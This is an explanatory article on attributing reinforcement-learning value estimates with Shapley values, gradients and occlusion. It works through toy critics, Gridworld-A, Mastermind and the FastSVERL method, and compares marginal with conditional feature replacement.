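# Shapley-value and gradient attributions of reinforcement-learning value functions

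## Value functions and what it means to attribute one

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the *agent*, learns by trial and error to collect reward. The agent acts on an *environment*, such as a video game, a simulated robot or a road network. Many agents learn to estimate the future reward from any given situation as a single number. Attribution methods split this number among the parts of the agent's input to show which parts raised it and which lowered it. These methods are part of explainable reinforcement learning. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews more than 250 papers in the field.

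### States, rewards and returns

At each time step the environment is in some *state*, s. The agent observes the state and picks an *action*, a. The environment then moves to a new state and produces a *reward*, r, which is a number. The agent's *policy*, usually written π, is the rule it uses to pick actions. A policy may fix one action for each state or give each action a probability.

Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, call the parts of a state *state features*. These are numerical values that describe what the agent observes, such as a vehicle's velocity or the x-coordinate of a robot. For an agent that plays from the screen, the features may be raw pixels. An agent may observe less than the full state. In a maze, for example, the same view of a door might come from many different places. Writers often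 use "state" for whatever the agent receives as input, and the input is what matters for attribution.

Agents do not usually aim at the next reward alone. They aim at the *return*, G, which is the discounted sum of the rewards from a given moment on:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024), γ is 0.99, so a reward of 1 contributes 0.86 to the return if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17. This small difference is enough to make the shorter route better.

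Three quantities build on the return:

- The **value function**, V(s), is the expected return from state s when the agent follows its policy.
- The **Q-value**, Q(s,a), is the expected return when the agent takes action a in state s and follows its policy afterwards.
- The **advantage**, A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s), is how much better or worse action a is than what the policy would get on average.

V(s) is the average of the Q-values, weighted by how often the policy picks each action, so the advantages in any state average to zero under the same weights.

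Murphy illustrates these definitions with a column of five squares. The top and bottom squares end the game. Entering the bottom one gives a reward of 1, and no other move gives a reward. The agent starts on one of the three middle squares and can move up or down. With γ = 0.9 and a policy of always moving down, the middle squares have values 1, 0.9 and 0.81, from lowest to highest. Moving up from the center square and then following the policy has a Q-value of about 0.73, so its advantage is about −0.17.

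The value of a square depends on the policy. An agent that wandered at random would sometimes fall off the top of the column, so every one of those values would be lower. Any attribution of V(s) therefore also depends on both the state and the policy.

### How an agent learns a value estimate

The agent has no access to the true V and has to estimate it from experience. One way is to play to the end, add up the discounted rewards, and move the estimate for each visited state towards the total. Such totals vary a great deal from one run to the next, and the agent can learn nothing until the run is over. Temporal-difference (TD) learning gets around both problems. It relies on the fact that the return from now equals the next reward plus γ times the return from the next state. When the agent moves from s to s′ and receives r, the *TD error* is

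δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

and the learning rule replaces V(s) with V(s) + ηδ, where η is a step size. The estimate for one state moves towards a target that itself contains an estimate, a trick that goes by the name of *bootstrapping*.

In the column of squares, every estimate now starts at 0, the step size is 1, and the agent starts on the highest of the three middle squares and always moves down. On the first run, the only non-zero TD error comes at the last step, and the estimate for the lowest middle square rises to 1. On the second run, the estimate for the square above it rises to 0.9. On the third, the estimate for the highest rises to 0.81, and after that every TD error is zero. The reward's effect on the estimates moves back one square per run. A TD error of zero does not mean that an estimate is right. On the first run, the error at the highest middle square was zero because its estimate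 and the one for the square below it were both still 0, and both were wrong.

A game with millions of possible screens has too many states for a table of values, so a neural network estimates the values instead. Changing the network's weights to correct the estimate for one state also shifts the estimates for other states, which can make learning fail. Murphy describes a classic case, Baird's counterexample, which has seven states and two actions. The reward is always zero, so the true value of every state is zero, and some setting of the weights represents this exactly. Yet TD learning on data from a policy other than the one being evaluated drives the weights towards infinity.

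Most trained agents are far better than this, but the example shows the difference between the value function, which the environment and policy determine, and the *value estimate*, which is the network's output. Attribution methods explain the estimate, and an attribution can be perfectly accurate even when the estimate is wrong.

### Agents that act on their values, and agents that do not

How much a value estimate matters to behaviour depends on the design of the agent.

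Some agents choose actions directly from Q-values. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013) introduced the best-known of these, the deep Q-network (DQN). A neural network takes in recent images from an Atari game and estimates a Q-value for each available action. The agent takes the action with the highest estimate, apart from an occasional random move to explore. Training uses TD learning with the target r + γ max Q(s′,a′), where the maximum runs over the actions available in the next state. The Q-values are both the agent's value estimates and the basis for its decisions, so if a patch of pixels raises one Q-value above the rest, the agent's action changes.

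In *actor-critic* agents, the *actor* selects actions, while the *critic* estimates value and supplies the TD error that improves the actor (*Taxonomy and Trends in Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Control Systems*, 2025). In the column of squares, suppose the actor tries moving up from the middle square. The critic's estimates are 0.9 for the middle square and 0.81 for the one above, so the TD error is 0.9 × 0.81 − 0.9, or about −0.17, which is the advantage of the detour. Because the error is negative, the update makes the actor less likely to move up from that square in future.

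*Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Puigdomènech Badia et al., 2016) introduced A3C, an influential agent of this kind. Many copies of the agent play in parallel and send their updates to shared weights. The policy and the value estimate come from separate output layers on top of one common network. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski et al., 2017) introduced PPO, which limits how far each update can move the policy. PPO trains its critic by penalising the squared difference between the value estimate and a target, and it uses the critic's estimates to compute the advantages that train the actor. In the paper's simulated robot experiments, the actor and critic shared no weights.

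In A3C and PPO, the critic never chooses an action. It shapes the actor during training, through thousands of updates that raise the probability of some actions and lower that of others. Deleting the critic's output after training would not change how the agent plays. The critic is still relevant to understanding the agent, but an explanation of its output is at best indirect evidence about why the actor chooses the actions it does.

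Some designs fall in between. In some agents for continuous control, such as DDPG, the critic estimates Q-values and the actor learns by adjusting its action in the direction that raises the critic's estimate. An agent with a model of its environment can also use V to act, by predicting where each action leads and comparing the values of the resulting states. Both the DQN and actor-critic designs remain current. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) presents DQN with its TD target and PPO with advantages built from TD errors as working methods.

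### What an attribution is

Suppose a critic puts the value of the present state at 8. An *attribution* gives each input feature a number, its share in that output. But its share in what, exactly? The natural answer is "in the 8", and it is not quite right. A feature can only make a difference relative to some alternative, so the quantity to split is a difference:

V(s) − V(baseline)

The *baseline* is a reference input, or a distribution of reference inputs, against which to compare the output. Sarpong and Commey (2026) phrase the choice of baseline as the question "Compared to what?" in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*. An attribution satisfies *completeness* if its shares add up exactly to the difference between the output and the baseline output.

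The choice of baseline can change what an attribution explains. For the earlier state with value 8, a baseline worth 0 gives attributions that sum to 8 and explain why the state is good. A baseline worth 9.5 gives attributions that sum to −1.5 and explain why the same state is worse than the baseline. If the baseline is an average state that is also worth 8, the attributions sum to 0, though individual ones may still be large. These explanations don't contradict each other, because each compares the state with a different baseline.

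The common baselines that Sarpong and Commey list include an all-zero input, the average input, samples from the training data, and a blurred copy of an image. Beechey and colleagues instead use the prediction made without knowing any of the features. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) does the same, and divides up the difference between the return predicted with no knowledge of the state and the return predicted with full knowledge of it.

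In control tasks, an all-zero baseline is often not neutral. Consider an agent that balances a pole on a moving cart, with four inputs: the cart's position and speed, and the pole's angle and speed of rotation. When all four are zero, the cart is at the centre and the pole is upright and still, which is about the best possible state. An attribution against this baseline would then describe how much each input has lowered the value from near its maximum, and someone who read it as a list of what the agent values would mistake harmful inputs for desirable ones.

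In the literature on training actors, "baseline" often means a quantity, usually the critic's own estimate, that the learning rule subtracts from the return to make updates less noisy. The baseline of an attribution is unrelated.

Methods for doing the splitting fall into three families that matter for value estimates:

- **Shapley methods**, which come from cooperative game theory, take a feature's contribution to be the change in output when that feature becomes known, averaged over every order in which the features could become known.
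- **Gradient methods** use the slope of the network's output with respect to each input, either at the input itself or summed along a path that leads there from the baseline.
- **Occlusion methods** cover, blur or remove part of the input and measure how much the output changes.

Shapley values have completeness, and so do integrated gradients, the best-known method that sums along a path. Raw gradients and occlusion scores generally do not, so they should not be read as shares of a total.

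The choice of method matters in practice. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods across four tasks, none specific to value functions. The median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, so the methods often disagreed about which features mattered most.

### Why attribute a value estimate

One reason to attribute a value function is to check an agent before trusting it with a control task. Beechey and colleagues ask whether an operator who cannot understand an agent's decisions should let it run a nuclear fusion reactor. The operator might at least want to know that the value estimate responds to the plasma and not to a stuck sensor.

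A second use is finding systematic errors in value estimates. Q-learning, for example, takes the maximum over several noisy estimates, which tends to select one that is too high. If an agent rates a hopeless position at 8, an engineer would want to know which part of the input is responsible, since that suggests what training data to add.

The most ambitious use is to infer what an agent has learned to pursue. If the value estimate jumps whenever a certain object comes into view, the agent may have learned to seek that object, whether or not its designers intended this. Researchers have tried this with an agent trained on the platform game CoinRun. This inference is much less reliable than the other two, because an actor-critic agent does not use the critic's estimate to select actions.

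### Two toy critics

Real critics have thousands of inputs and no known right answer, so it helps to have two critics small enough that anyone can check an attribution by hand.

The **"both needed" critic** has the inputs *key* and *door*. Each is 1 if the thing is present and 0 if it is absent:

V = 10 × key × door

An agent that holds the key and stands at the door can collect a reward of 10. Without either one, it gets nothing.

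The **"either suffices" critic** has the inputs *exitA* and *exitB*, each 1 if that exit is open and 0 if it is shut:

V = 10 × min(1, exitA + exitB)

One open exit is enough to collect the 10, and a second adds nothing.

In both cases, both inputs are 1 in the state to explain and 0 in the baseline.

| First input | Second input | "Both needed" | "Either suffices" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
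| 1 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 10 |

Both critics output 0 at the baseline and 10 at the state to explain, so any method that satisfies completeness gives attributions that sum to 10 for each critic. The critics differ in between, when only one input has changed. Both formulas also accept fractional inputs, which gradient methods will need. With each input at 0.5, the "both needed" critic outputs 2.5 and the "either suffices" critic outputs 10. Neither critic is trained, so a badly fitted network cannot be the reason for an odd-looking attribution.

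## Shapley values of a value estimate

Each toy critic leaves 10 points of estimated return to divide between two inputs. In 1953, the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published a rule for dividing what a group of players earns together. The rule works just as well when the players are a critic's inputs and the earnings are its output.

### The formula and its axioms

A *coalitional game* consists of a set of n players and a characteristic function v. For any group of players C, called a *coalition*, v(C) is the payoff the group would obtain without the others.

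Beechey and colleagues give the example of a parliament with 100 seats, where two large parties hold 49 each and a small party holds 2. Passing a vote takes a majority, so v is 1 for any coalition that has one and 0 for any other. No party has a majority alone, but any two do together. How much of the payoff should each party get credit for?

A party's Shapley value is the average change in payoff when it joins, taken over every order of joining. Three parties can join in six orders, and in each the payoff goes from 0 to 1 when the second party joins. Each party comes second in two of the six orders, so each has a Shapley value of 1/3, and the party with 2 seats has as much voting power as a party with 49.

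Many orders produce the same change in payoff, which allows a shorter sum over coalitions:

φᵢ = Σ [ |C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C) ]

The sum runs over all coalitions C without player i, and |C| is the number of players in C. The right-hand bracket is the change in payoff when i joins C. The left-hand bracket is the fraction of all n! orders in which exactly the members of C come before i. For the small party, the coalitions are the empty one, each large party alone, and both large parties together. Their weights are 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3, and the changes in payoff are 0, 1, 1 and 0. The weighted sum is 1/3, as before.

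Shapley proved that this is the only formula that satisfies four axioms:

- **Completeness** (or efficiency): the shares add up to the payoff of all the players together minus the payoff of none.
- **Linearity**: if a new game's payoff is a weighted sum of the payoffs in two other games, each player's share is the same weighted sum of that player's shares.
- **Symmetry**: two players who add the same amount to every coalition get the same share.
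- **Nullity**: a player who adds nothing to any coalition gets nothing.

Nullity does not follow from completeness, linearity and symmetry, contrary to a remark by Beechey and colleagues. Splitting the total equally among all players satisfies those three axioms but violates nullity, because it gives a share to players who contribute nothing.

Textbooks often also assume that merging two coalitions never lowers their joint payoff. Shapley's formula does not need this assumption, and value estimates often violate it. For example, learning that a vehicle's fuel tank is nearly empty should lower the estimate, and the fuel gauge then gets a negative share.

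### A critic as a game

When the formula is applied to a critic, the players are the features of state s, and the payoff v(C) is the return that the critic would predict from s if only the features in C were known. Beechey and colleagues call this the *prediction game*. The payoff is the critic's ordinary output when every feature is known and the baseline when none are. The axioms still hold. By linearity, for example, if an agent averages the outputs of two critics, the attributions of the average are the averages of the two critics' attributions. This is not guaranteed if the agent takes the lower of the two outputs.

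A critic needs a value for every input, so unknown inputs need substitute values, and the choice of substitutes can change the result. For the toy critics, each unknown input takes its baseline value of 0.

In the "both needed" critic, if the key becomes known first, the estimate stays at 0, so the key gets 0 for this order. When the door becomes known too, the estimate rises to 10, so the door gets 10. In the opposite order, the door gets 0 and the key gets 10. Averaged over the two orders, each input gets 5.

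In the "either suffices" critic, whichever exit is added first raises the estimate to 10, and the other adds nothing. Each exit comes first in one of the two orders, so each one's average contribution is again 5.

The attributions are 5 and 5 for both critics, but removing the key lowers one critic's estimate by 10, while shutting one exit leaves the other's unchanged. A share of 5 therefore does not mean that either estimate would drop by 5 without that feature.

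Could a cleverer method avoid this? Not while it keeps to one number per input. In each critic the two inputs play interchangeable roles, so any method that satisfies both symmetry and completeness has to answer 5 and 5. To tell the critics apart takes a further number, such as the *interaction* between the two inputs:

v(both) − v(first only) − v(second only) + v(neither)

This is 10 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 10 for the "both needed" critic and 10 − 10 − 10 + 0 = −10 for the "either suffices" critic. A positive interaction means that each input adds more when the other is present, and a negative one means that the inputs can replace each other. With many features there are many pairs, triples and larger groups to check, which is one reason why people report only the individual shares.

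### A grid worked in full

The toy critics came with a convenient baseline, but in a real environment the natural baseline is the average estimate over the states the agent visits. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2023) work through a small case, Gridworld-A, in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*.

The grid is two squares wide and three squares high, and the two squares in the top row are goals. The agent starts on one of the two bottom squares, chosen at random, and can move north, south, east or west. Each move gives a reward of −1, and reaching a goal adds 10. There is no discounting. The features are the agent's x-coordinate and y-coordinate.

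The best policy is to go north from every square. From the bottom row (states 1 and 2) this takes two moves, and the return is −1 − 1 + 10 = 8. From the middle row (states 3 and 4) it takes one move, and the return is 9. The Q-values for North in the four states are 8, 8, 9 and 9. Because the agent always goes north, these Q-values are also the state values.

An agent that follows this policy is equally likely to be in any of the four states. Someone who knows nothing about where the agent is should therefore predict the average, 8.5. For state 1, where x = 1 and y = 1, the characteristic function is:

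| Known features | States that fit | Predicted return |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 8.5 |
| x = 1 | 1, 3 | 8.5 |
| y = 1 | 1, 2 | 8 |
| x = 1, y = 1 | 1 | 8 |

Revealing the y-coordinate changes the prediction from 8.5 to 8 whether or not x is already known, so its Shapley value is −0.5. Revealing the x-coordinate changes nothing in either order, so its Shapley value is 0. The two values sum to −0.5, which is 8 minus 8.5, as completeness requires.

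The Shapley values show only that the estimate for state 1 is half a point below average and that the whole shortfall comes from the agent being in the bottom row. The −0.5 does not mean that the agent would collect a different return if it could not see its y-coordinate.

In states 3 and 4 the y-coordinate gets +0.5 instead, so its average over the four states is zero. Beechey and colleagues prove in their 2025 framework that every feature's attributions average to zero over the states the agent actually visits, provided that unknown features follow the distribution of those states. This happens because the baseline is itself an average, and deviations from an average cancel. Ranking features by their mean attribution would therefore leave them all tied at zero. A ranking requires taking absolute values before averaging, or averaging over a different set of states.

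The same paper includes an example where the sign of an attribution is easy to misread. In the code-breaking game Mastermind, the agent has to find a hidden code using clues it gets after each guess. In this version, the code has two letters, each A or B, and the agent has three guesses. The reward is −1 for a wrong guess and 0 for a right one. The hidden code is AB, and the agent first guesses AA. It gets the clue that one letter is correct and in the right place. This clue gets a large negative share in the attribution of the value estimate.

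The clue has a negative share because the agent could have received a better one. The clue is useful, since it cuts the possible codes to AB and BA, but a clue of zero would have left only BB. With two codes left, the next guess fails half of the time, so the expected return is −0.5, compared with 0 when only one code is left.

### What exact computation costs

A game with n players has 2ⁿ coalitions, and the exact formula needs the payoff of every one. That is 256 payoffs for 8 features and about 69 billion for 36, and each payoff is an average over states. Even the Mastermind boards in this literature have up to 36 features, and an agent that plays from the screen has thousands.

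One way round the cost is to sample orderings instead of going through them all. Erik Štrumbelj and Igor Kononenko developed this method for ordinary prediction models, and Beechey and colleagues adapt it to value estimates. To estimate the share of feature i in state s:

1. Draw a random ordering of the features and let C be the ones that come before i.
2. Draw a state that agrees with s on C and on i, and record the critic's estimate for it.
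3. Draw another state that agrees with s on C alone, and subtract the critic's estimate for that one.
4. Repeat many times and average the differences.

Each draw for the y-coordinate in state 1 of Gridworld-A gives either 0 or −1 with equal probability, and the average approaches the Shapley value of −0.5. After 100 draws the typical error is about 0.05, and cutting it to a tenth of that takes 10,000 draws. Sampling therefore gives a rough estimate quickly, but a precise one takes much more computation. With 36 features, 100 draws per feature require 7,200 calls to the critic, compared with 69 billion for the exact calculation.

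Kernel SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017, takes a different route. It relies on the fact that Shapley values are also the solution to a regression problem. Suppose someone tries to predict the payoff of every coalition by giving each feature a fixed number and adding up the numbers of the members. The Shapley values are the numbers that make the weighted squared error as small as possible:

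minimise Σ p(C) × [ v(C) − v(∅) − Σ φᵢ ]²

The inner sum runs over the features in C, and the φᵢ of all the features together must add up to the full output minus the baseline. The weight of a coalition is proportional to

p(C) ∝ (n − 1) / [ (n choose |C|) × |C| × (n − |C|) ]

These weights favour very small and very large coalitions. With eight features, a coalition of one or seven has 20 times the weight of a coalition of four. This makes sense because a feature's effect is easiest to see when it is nearly alone or the only one missing. Kernel SHAP evaluates a sample of coalitions and then solves for every feature's attribution at once.

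The regression fits both toy critics poorly. Its best coefficients are 5 and 5 for each critic, so it predicts a payoff of 5 for one input alone. The "both needed" critic outputs 0 in that case and the "either suffices" critic outputs 10, so the errors are equal in size and opposite in sign. A Shapley value is therefore a feature's coefficient in the best additive summary of the critic, and that summary can be poor even when the coefficients are exactly right.

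### Early uses of SHAP on value networks

Lundberg and Lee's method is part of SHAP, a popular Python package that approximates Shapley values for almost any model. Researchers soon applied it to reinforcement-learning agents.

One early application was emergency control of power grids, the rapid measures that keep a grid stable after a fault. A conference version appeared in 2020, and Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) followed with a journal version, *Explainable AI in Deep Reinforcement Learning Models for Power System Emergency Control*. According to Beechey and colleagues, this work applied SHAP directly to the agent's state-value function. This treats the critic like any other prediction model, with grid measurements as inputs and estimated return as the output.

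Schreiber, Ramos and Bazzan (2021), in *Towards Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Signal Control*, combined SHAP with a deep Q-learning agent that controls traffic lights, to show how each traffic feature affects each available action. Compared with lights on a fixed timetable, their approach improved travel time by 21.49%, waiting time by 27.97% and speed by 20.87%. These figures are evidence that the controller works, but not that the attributions are accurate, since the agent can control the lights well even if its Q-values are explained incorrectly.

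Deep Q-learning agents train on a store of past experience, the *replay buffer*, which can take up a lot of memory. A later study, *Explaining Deep Q-Learning Experience Replay with SHapley Additive exPlanations* (2023), used Deep SHAP, a version of the method for neural networks, to look for buffers that could be smaller, and concluded that reducing them was feasible. This is a better kind of test because the attributions inform a decision that can turn out well or badly.

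Beechey and colleagues criticize the early applications for using the SHAP package, which assumes that features are independent, though the features of a state rarely are. They also object that the early papers did not work out what a Shapley value of a value function means before interpreting it. Both criticisms seem fair, and the second explains why the Gridworld-A calculation was worth doing, because four states are few enough to see exactly what the −0.5 refers to. Other work, such as *ReShap* (2026), uses the same formula to split the policy's output instead of the value estimate.

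### Training a network to produce the attributions

Sampling and Kernel SHAP run a new estimation for every state. This is fine for explaining one decision but slow for a million states, and the attributions go out of date as soon as further learning changes the agent's value function.

A learned explainer avoids the repetition. It is a second network that takes in a state and outputs the attributions in one pass. FastSHAP did this for ordinary prediction models in 2021. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* introduced FastSVERL in 2025, which does it for reinforcement learning. For a value estimate, FastSVERL works in three steps.

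The first step trains a *characteristic model*, a network that estimates v(C) for any state and any coalition. Each training example takes a state from the agent's experience and replaces a random set of its features with a value that no real state contains. The network is trained to predict the critic's output for the original state, but it can't always do so exactly. In Gridworld-A, with x = 1 visible and y hidden, that output is sometimes 8 and sometimes 9. The average squared error is smallest when the network outputs 8.5, which is the characteristic value. That minimum error is 0.25, and further training can't reduce it.

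The second step trains a *Shapley model*, which takes the complete state and outputs one number per feature. Training samples a random state and draws a coalition C according to the Kernel SHAP weights. The loss is the squared difference between the sum of the model's outputs for the features in C and v(C) − v(∅), where v(C) comes from the characteristic model. This is Kernel SHAP's regression, but with one network fitted to all states.

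The third step is a correction. Nothing in the training forces the model's outputs, written φ̂, to satisfy completeness, so FastSVERL divides whatever is missing equally among the features:

φᵢ = φ̂ᵢ + (1/n) × [ V(s) − v(∅) − Σ φ̂ⱼ ]

The toy critics show that this correction can supply most of the final attribution, although it looks like a small repair for rounding errors. Training uses only coalitions that are neither empty nor complete, so with two inputs the Shapley model is trained on each input alone and never on the pair. For the "both needed" critic, each input alone is worth 0, so a perfectly trained model outputs 0 and 0. These sum to 10 less than they should, and the correction adds 5 to each. For the "either suffices" critic, each input alone is worth 10, so the model outputs 10 and 10. These sum to 10 more than they should, and the correction subtracts 5 from each. Both critics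 end with the correct values, 5 and 5, but the correction has removed the difference between them that was visible in the raw outputs.

The correction also makes the attributions add up to the right total however badly the model has learned, so a correct total is no evidence that the individual shares are correct.

The paper proves that the method recovers the exact Shapley values for every state the policy visits if the networks are flexible enough and training finds the best possible weights. Real training is not guaranteed to find those weights, so the experiments are needed to check the method's accuracy in practice.

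### How accurate the learned attributions are

Measuring accuracy requires the exact answer for comparison, which limits the tests to small problems. The main test problem is Mastermind-222, which has two-letter codes, a two-letter alphabet and two guesses. It has 8 features and 53 states. The agent is a deep Q-network.

In the main experiment, which explains the return the agent actually obtains, each trained model had a mean squared error below 0.01, averaged over all states and features. Errors were also low when the test was repeated for value estimates in the paper's appendix, on Mastermind-222 and on Mastermind-333, which has 15 features and more than 100,000 states. A mean squared error of 0.01 corresponds to a typical error of 0.1. Returns on Mastermind-222 run from −2 (both guesses wrong) to 1 (first guess right), so an error of 0.1 is small for a large share but serious for a share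 close to zero.

Errors in the characteristic model also carry over to the Shapley model. A Shapley model trained on the characteristic model's output was less accurate than one trained on exact characteristic values.

That is one reason to want a version without the characteristic model. In the *single-sample* variant, the training target for a coalition is the critic's estimate for one stored state that agrees with s on the known features. In Gridworld-A, with only x = 1 known, the target would be 8 about half the time and 9 otherwise. Each target is wrong, but they average 8.5, and a model that minimises squared error learns the average. Individual updates are noisier, but there is no characteristic model to train, and so no errors from it to affect the result.

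In a test on action probabilities in Mastermind-222, the single-sample variant halved the total training time and matched the accuracy of a model trained on exact characteristic values. The appendix reports the same pattern for value estimates, with faster convergence and no inherited error. However, the variant needs stored states that match s on the known features, and these may be scarce when there are many features or when the features are continuous. If the only stored match is s itself, the target is V(s), as though the hidden features were known. The paper suggests learning a model of the agent's state distribution instead, which would again require training an extra network.

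For larger boards there is no exact answer to compare with. The paper reports whether training settles down, how long it takes, and how much loss remains. These are the results for value estimates, averaged over 10 runs, on boards with four-letter codes and an alphabet of three letters:

| Guesses allowed | Features | States (at least) | Updates, characteristic model | Updates, Shapley model | Final loss, characteristic model | Final loss, Shapley model |
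|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 24 | 43 million | 1.08 million | 0.60 million | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| 5 | 30 | 3.5 billion | 1.07 million | 0.59 million | 0.27 | 0.18 |
| 6 | 36 | 280 billion | 0.99 million | 0.92 million | 0.03 | 0.17 |

From the smallest of these boards to the largest, the number of coalitions grows by a factor of 4,096 and the number of states by a factor of more than 6,000. Encouragingly, the number of training updates needed barely changes for the characteristic model and grows by about half for the Shapley model. In a separate test on grids of different sizes and dimensions, training time depended mostly on the number of states, and hardly at all on the number of features when the number of states stayed the same.

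The losses are much harder to interpret, and it would be a mistake to read them as errors. The characteristic model's loss cannot reach zero, because the model predicts the critic's output from partial information. A loss of 0.25 may or may not be the lowest any network could reach. The Shapley model's loss measures its fit to the characteristic model's output, so a low loss would show only that it fits an approximation, which could be wrong. A high loss would not prove failure either, because when features interact, no set of additive shares fits every coalition, and even a perfect Shapley model has some loss.

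The experiments on the large boards show that the method runs and converges with a manageable amount of computation. Any claim that its attributions are accurate on those boards is an extrapolation from Mastermind-222 and Mastermind-333.

### Keeping attributions current while the agent learns

Because the explainers are networks, they can keep training alongside the agent, so the attributions can follow the value estimate as it changes. Sampling would have to restart after every policy change.

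An agent's stored experience comes from older versions of its policy, which visited states in different proportions than the current policy does. FastSVERL compensates by weighting each stored sample by the probability of its action under the current policy divided by the probability under the policy that produced it. On Mastermind-222, this reduced the characteristic model's error for value estimates, but fresh data from the current policy gave a lower error.

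In the test of continuous updating, a deep Q-network was trained on Mastermind-222 together with a characteristic model and a Shapley model for its value estimates. The explainers received 1, 2, 10 or 50 updates for each update of the agent. The error was low at the start in every case because the true attributions and the outputs of an untrained explainer are both close to zero. The true attributions are small because an untrained agent's value estimates hardly depend on its inputs.

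With 1 or 2 explainer updates per agent update, the error of the attributions spiked as the agent's return rose sharply. The attributions were thus least reliable when the agent was learning fastest, which is probably when a developer would most want them. With 10 or 50 updates, the error stayed relatively low throughout, so more explainer updates largely solve the problem on a board with 53 states. On a large agent, that many updates could take more compute than training the agent itself.

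## What stands in for a feature that is left out

Every Shapley value of a critic depends on what stands in for the unknown features, and this choice can change the attributions a great deal. The toy critics used one fixed baseline value per input, while Gridworld-A used an average over the squares that fit the known coordinates.

### Marginal and conditional replacement

The simplest substitute for an omitted feature is a fixed value, but researchers more often average over many values, in two main ways. Let p(s′) be the fraction of time the agent spends in state s′ when it follows its policy.

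**Marginal replacement** keeps the known features of s and copies the unknown ones from another state s′, whether or not the two halves fit together:

v(C) = Σ p(s′) × V(features in C from s, all others from s′)

**Conditional replacement** averages the critic's estimates over complete states that share the known features with s:

v(C) = Σ p(s′ | C) × V(s′)

Here p(s′ | C) is the probability that the agent is in s′, given that the features in C have the same values as in s. Both sums run over all non-terminal states. Many papers call marginal replacement "off-manifold" and conditional replacement "on-manifold", where the manifold is the set of inputs that actually occur.

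Both formulas give the critic's average estimate when no features are known and V(s) when all are known. They therefore divide the same total, but may divide it differently. Sarpong and Commey note that the two are sure to agree only if the features are independent. The features are independent in Gridworld-A, where the agent is equally likely to be on any of the four squares, so its x-coordinate gives no information about its y-coordinate. Both kinds of replacement give −0.5 and 0 there. Most agents have inputs that vary together, such as a robot's joint angles and the position of its hand.

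### A road sign with two features

Beechey and colleagues give an example in which two features depend on each other completely. An autonomous vehicle navigates by road signs that each show a direction and a distance. The sign at the first junction shows "right, 10 miles" and the sign at the second shows "left, 2 miles". The rewards are the same as in Gridworld-A, so the first state is worth 8 and the second 9. The vehicle makes half of its decisions at each junction, so the baseline is 8.5.

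Under conditional replacement, knowing either that the sign points right or that it shows 10 miles is enough to identify the first junction, so the predicted return is 8. Whichever feature becomes known first lowers the prediction from 8.5 to 8, and the other then doesn't change it, so each gets −0.25. By the same reasoning, each gets +0.25 at the second junction.

These shares do not depend on how the critic arrives at 8 and 9. Suppose that the critic is a network that uses only the distance, and outputs 8 for 10 miles and 9 for 2 miles whatever the direction. Marginal replacement now gives a different answer for the first junction:

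| Known features | Conditional replacement | Marginal replacement |
|---|---|---|
| none | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| direction | 8 | 8.5 |
| distance | 8 | 8 |
| both | 8 | 8 |
| **Share of direction** | −0.25 | 0 |
| **Share of distance** | −0.25 | −0.5 |

When only the direction is known, marginal replacement fills in 10 miles half the time and 2 miles the other half, so the average stays at 8.5. Because direction never changes the output, its share is 0.

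The conditional shares also depend on where the agent goes. Suppose the vehicle circles back under a new policy and now makes three quarters of its decisions at the second junction, while the critic's outputs have not yet changed. The baseline rises to 8.75, and direction and distance now get −0.375 each at the first junction. The sign and the critic's output there are the same as before, but the attributions fall because the agent spends more time in a state with a higher critic output. Marginal replacement has a similar dependence because it also copies from a stock of states. In practice, the analyst supplies this stock as a *background dataset*, and a different dataset can give different attributions for the same network.

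### The case for marginal replacement

Lundberg and Lee's original SHAP paper defined v(C) with conditional replacement. Because conditional averages are hard to compute, their software used marginal replacement as an approximation. The approximation is exact if the features are independent. Other researchers then looked for better approximations of the conditional average.

*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) argued that this effort was a mistake and that the approximation was already the right quantity. Its example has the same structure as the road sign. A model outputs its first input, f(x₁, x₂) = x₁, and the two inputs are always equal, taking the value 0 or 1 with equal probability. Although x₂ has no effect on the output, conditional replacement gives it a share of x₁/2 − 1/4, which is never zero. Marginal replacement gives it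 zero.

This is consistent with the nullity axiom, by which a player who adds nothing gets nothing, because the axiom applies to the game and not to the model. Under conditional replacement, knowing x₂ helps to predict the output, so x₂ contributes to the game.

Janzing and colleagues argue for the marginal version on causal grounds. They distinguish the features of an object in the world from the numbers fed into a program. The program's inputs cause its output, so finding the effect of one input means setting it to a value and leaving the others alone. Setting x₁ by hand does not change x₂, even if the two always go together in nature. The marginal formula gives the average output after such an intervention, so it requires no knowledge of how the features influence each other in the world.

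Conditional replacement also needs far more data, because an analyst has to estimate the distribution of the unknown features given the known ones for many coalitions. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) notes that this distribution is usually unknown and tries estimating it with networks pretrained on tables of data. The simplest estimate, which averages over stored states whose known features match exactly, can be badly wrong. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) shows that conditional Shapley values are highly sensitive to sparse data and can be counterintuitive.

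The pole-balancing agent from the first section shows why. Its four inputs are continuous, so probably no two stored states share a value for any of them. Any single input then identifies one stored state, the one being explained. The first input to become known accounts for the whole difference from the baseline and the other three add nothing, so every input gets exactly a quarter of the difference, whichever critic is used.

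### The case for conditional replacement

Marginal replacement feeds the critic states that cannot occur. In the road-sign example, it combines "right" with "2 miles" and "left" with "10 miles", which the critic never trained on. This does no harm for the critic that uses only distance, but a network that uses both inputs could output anything for these signs.

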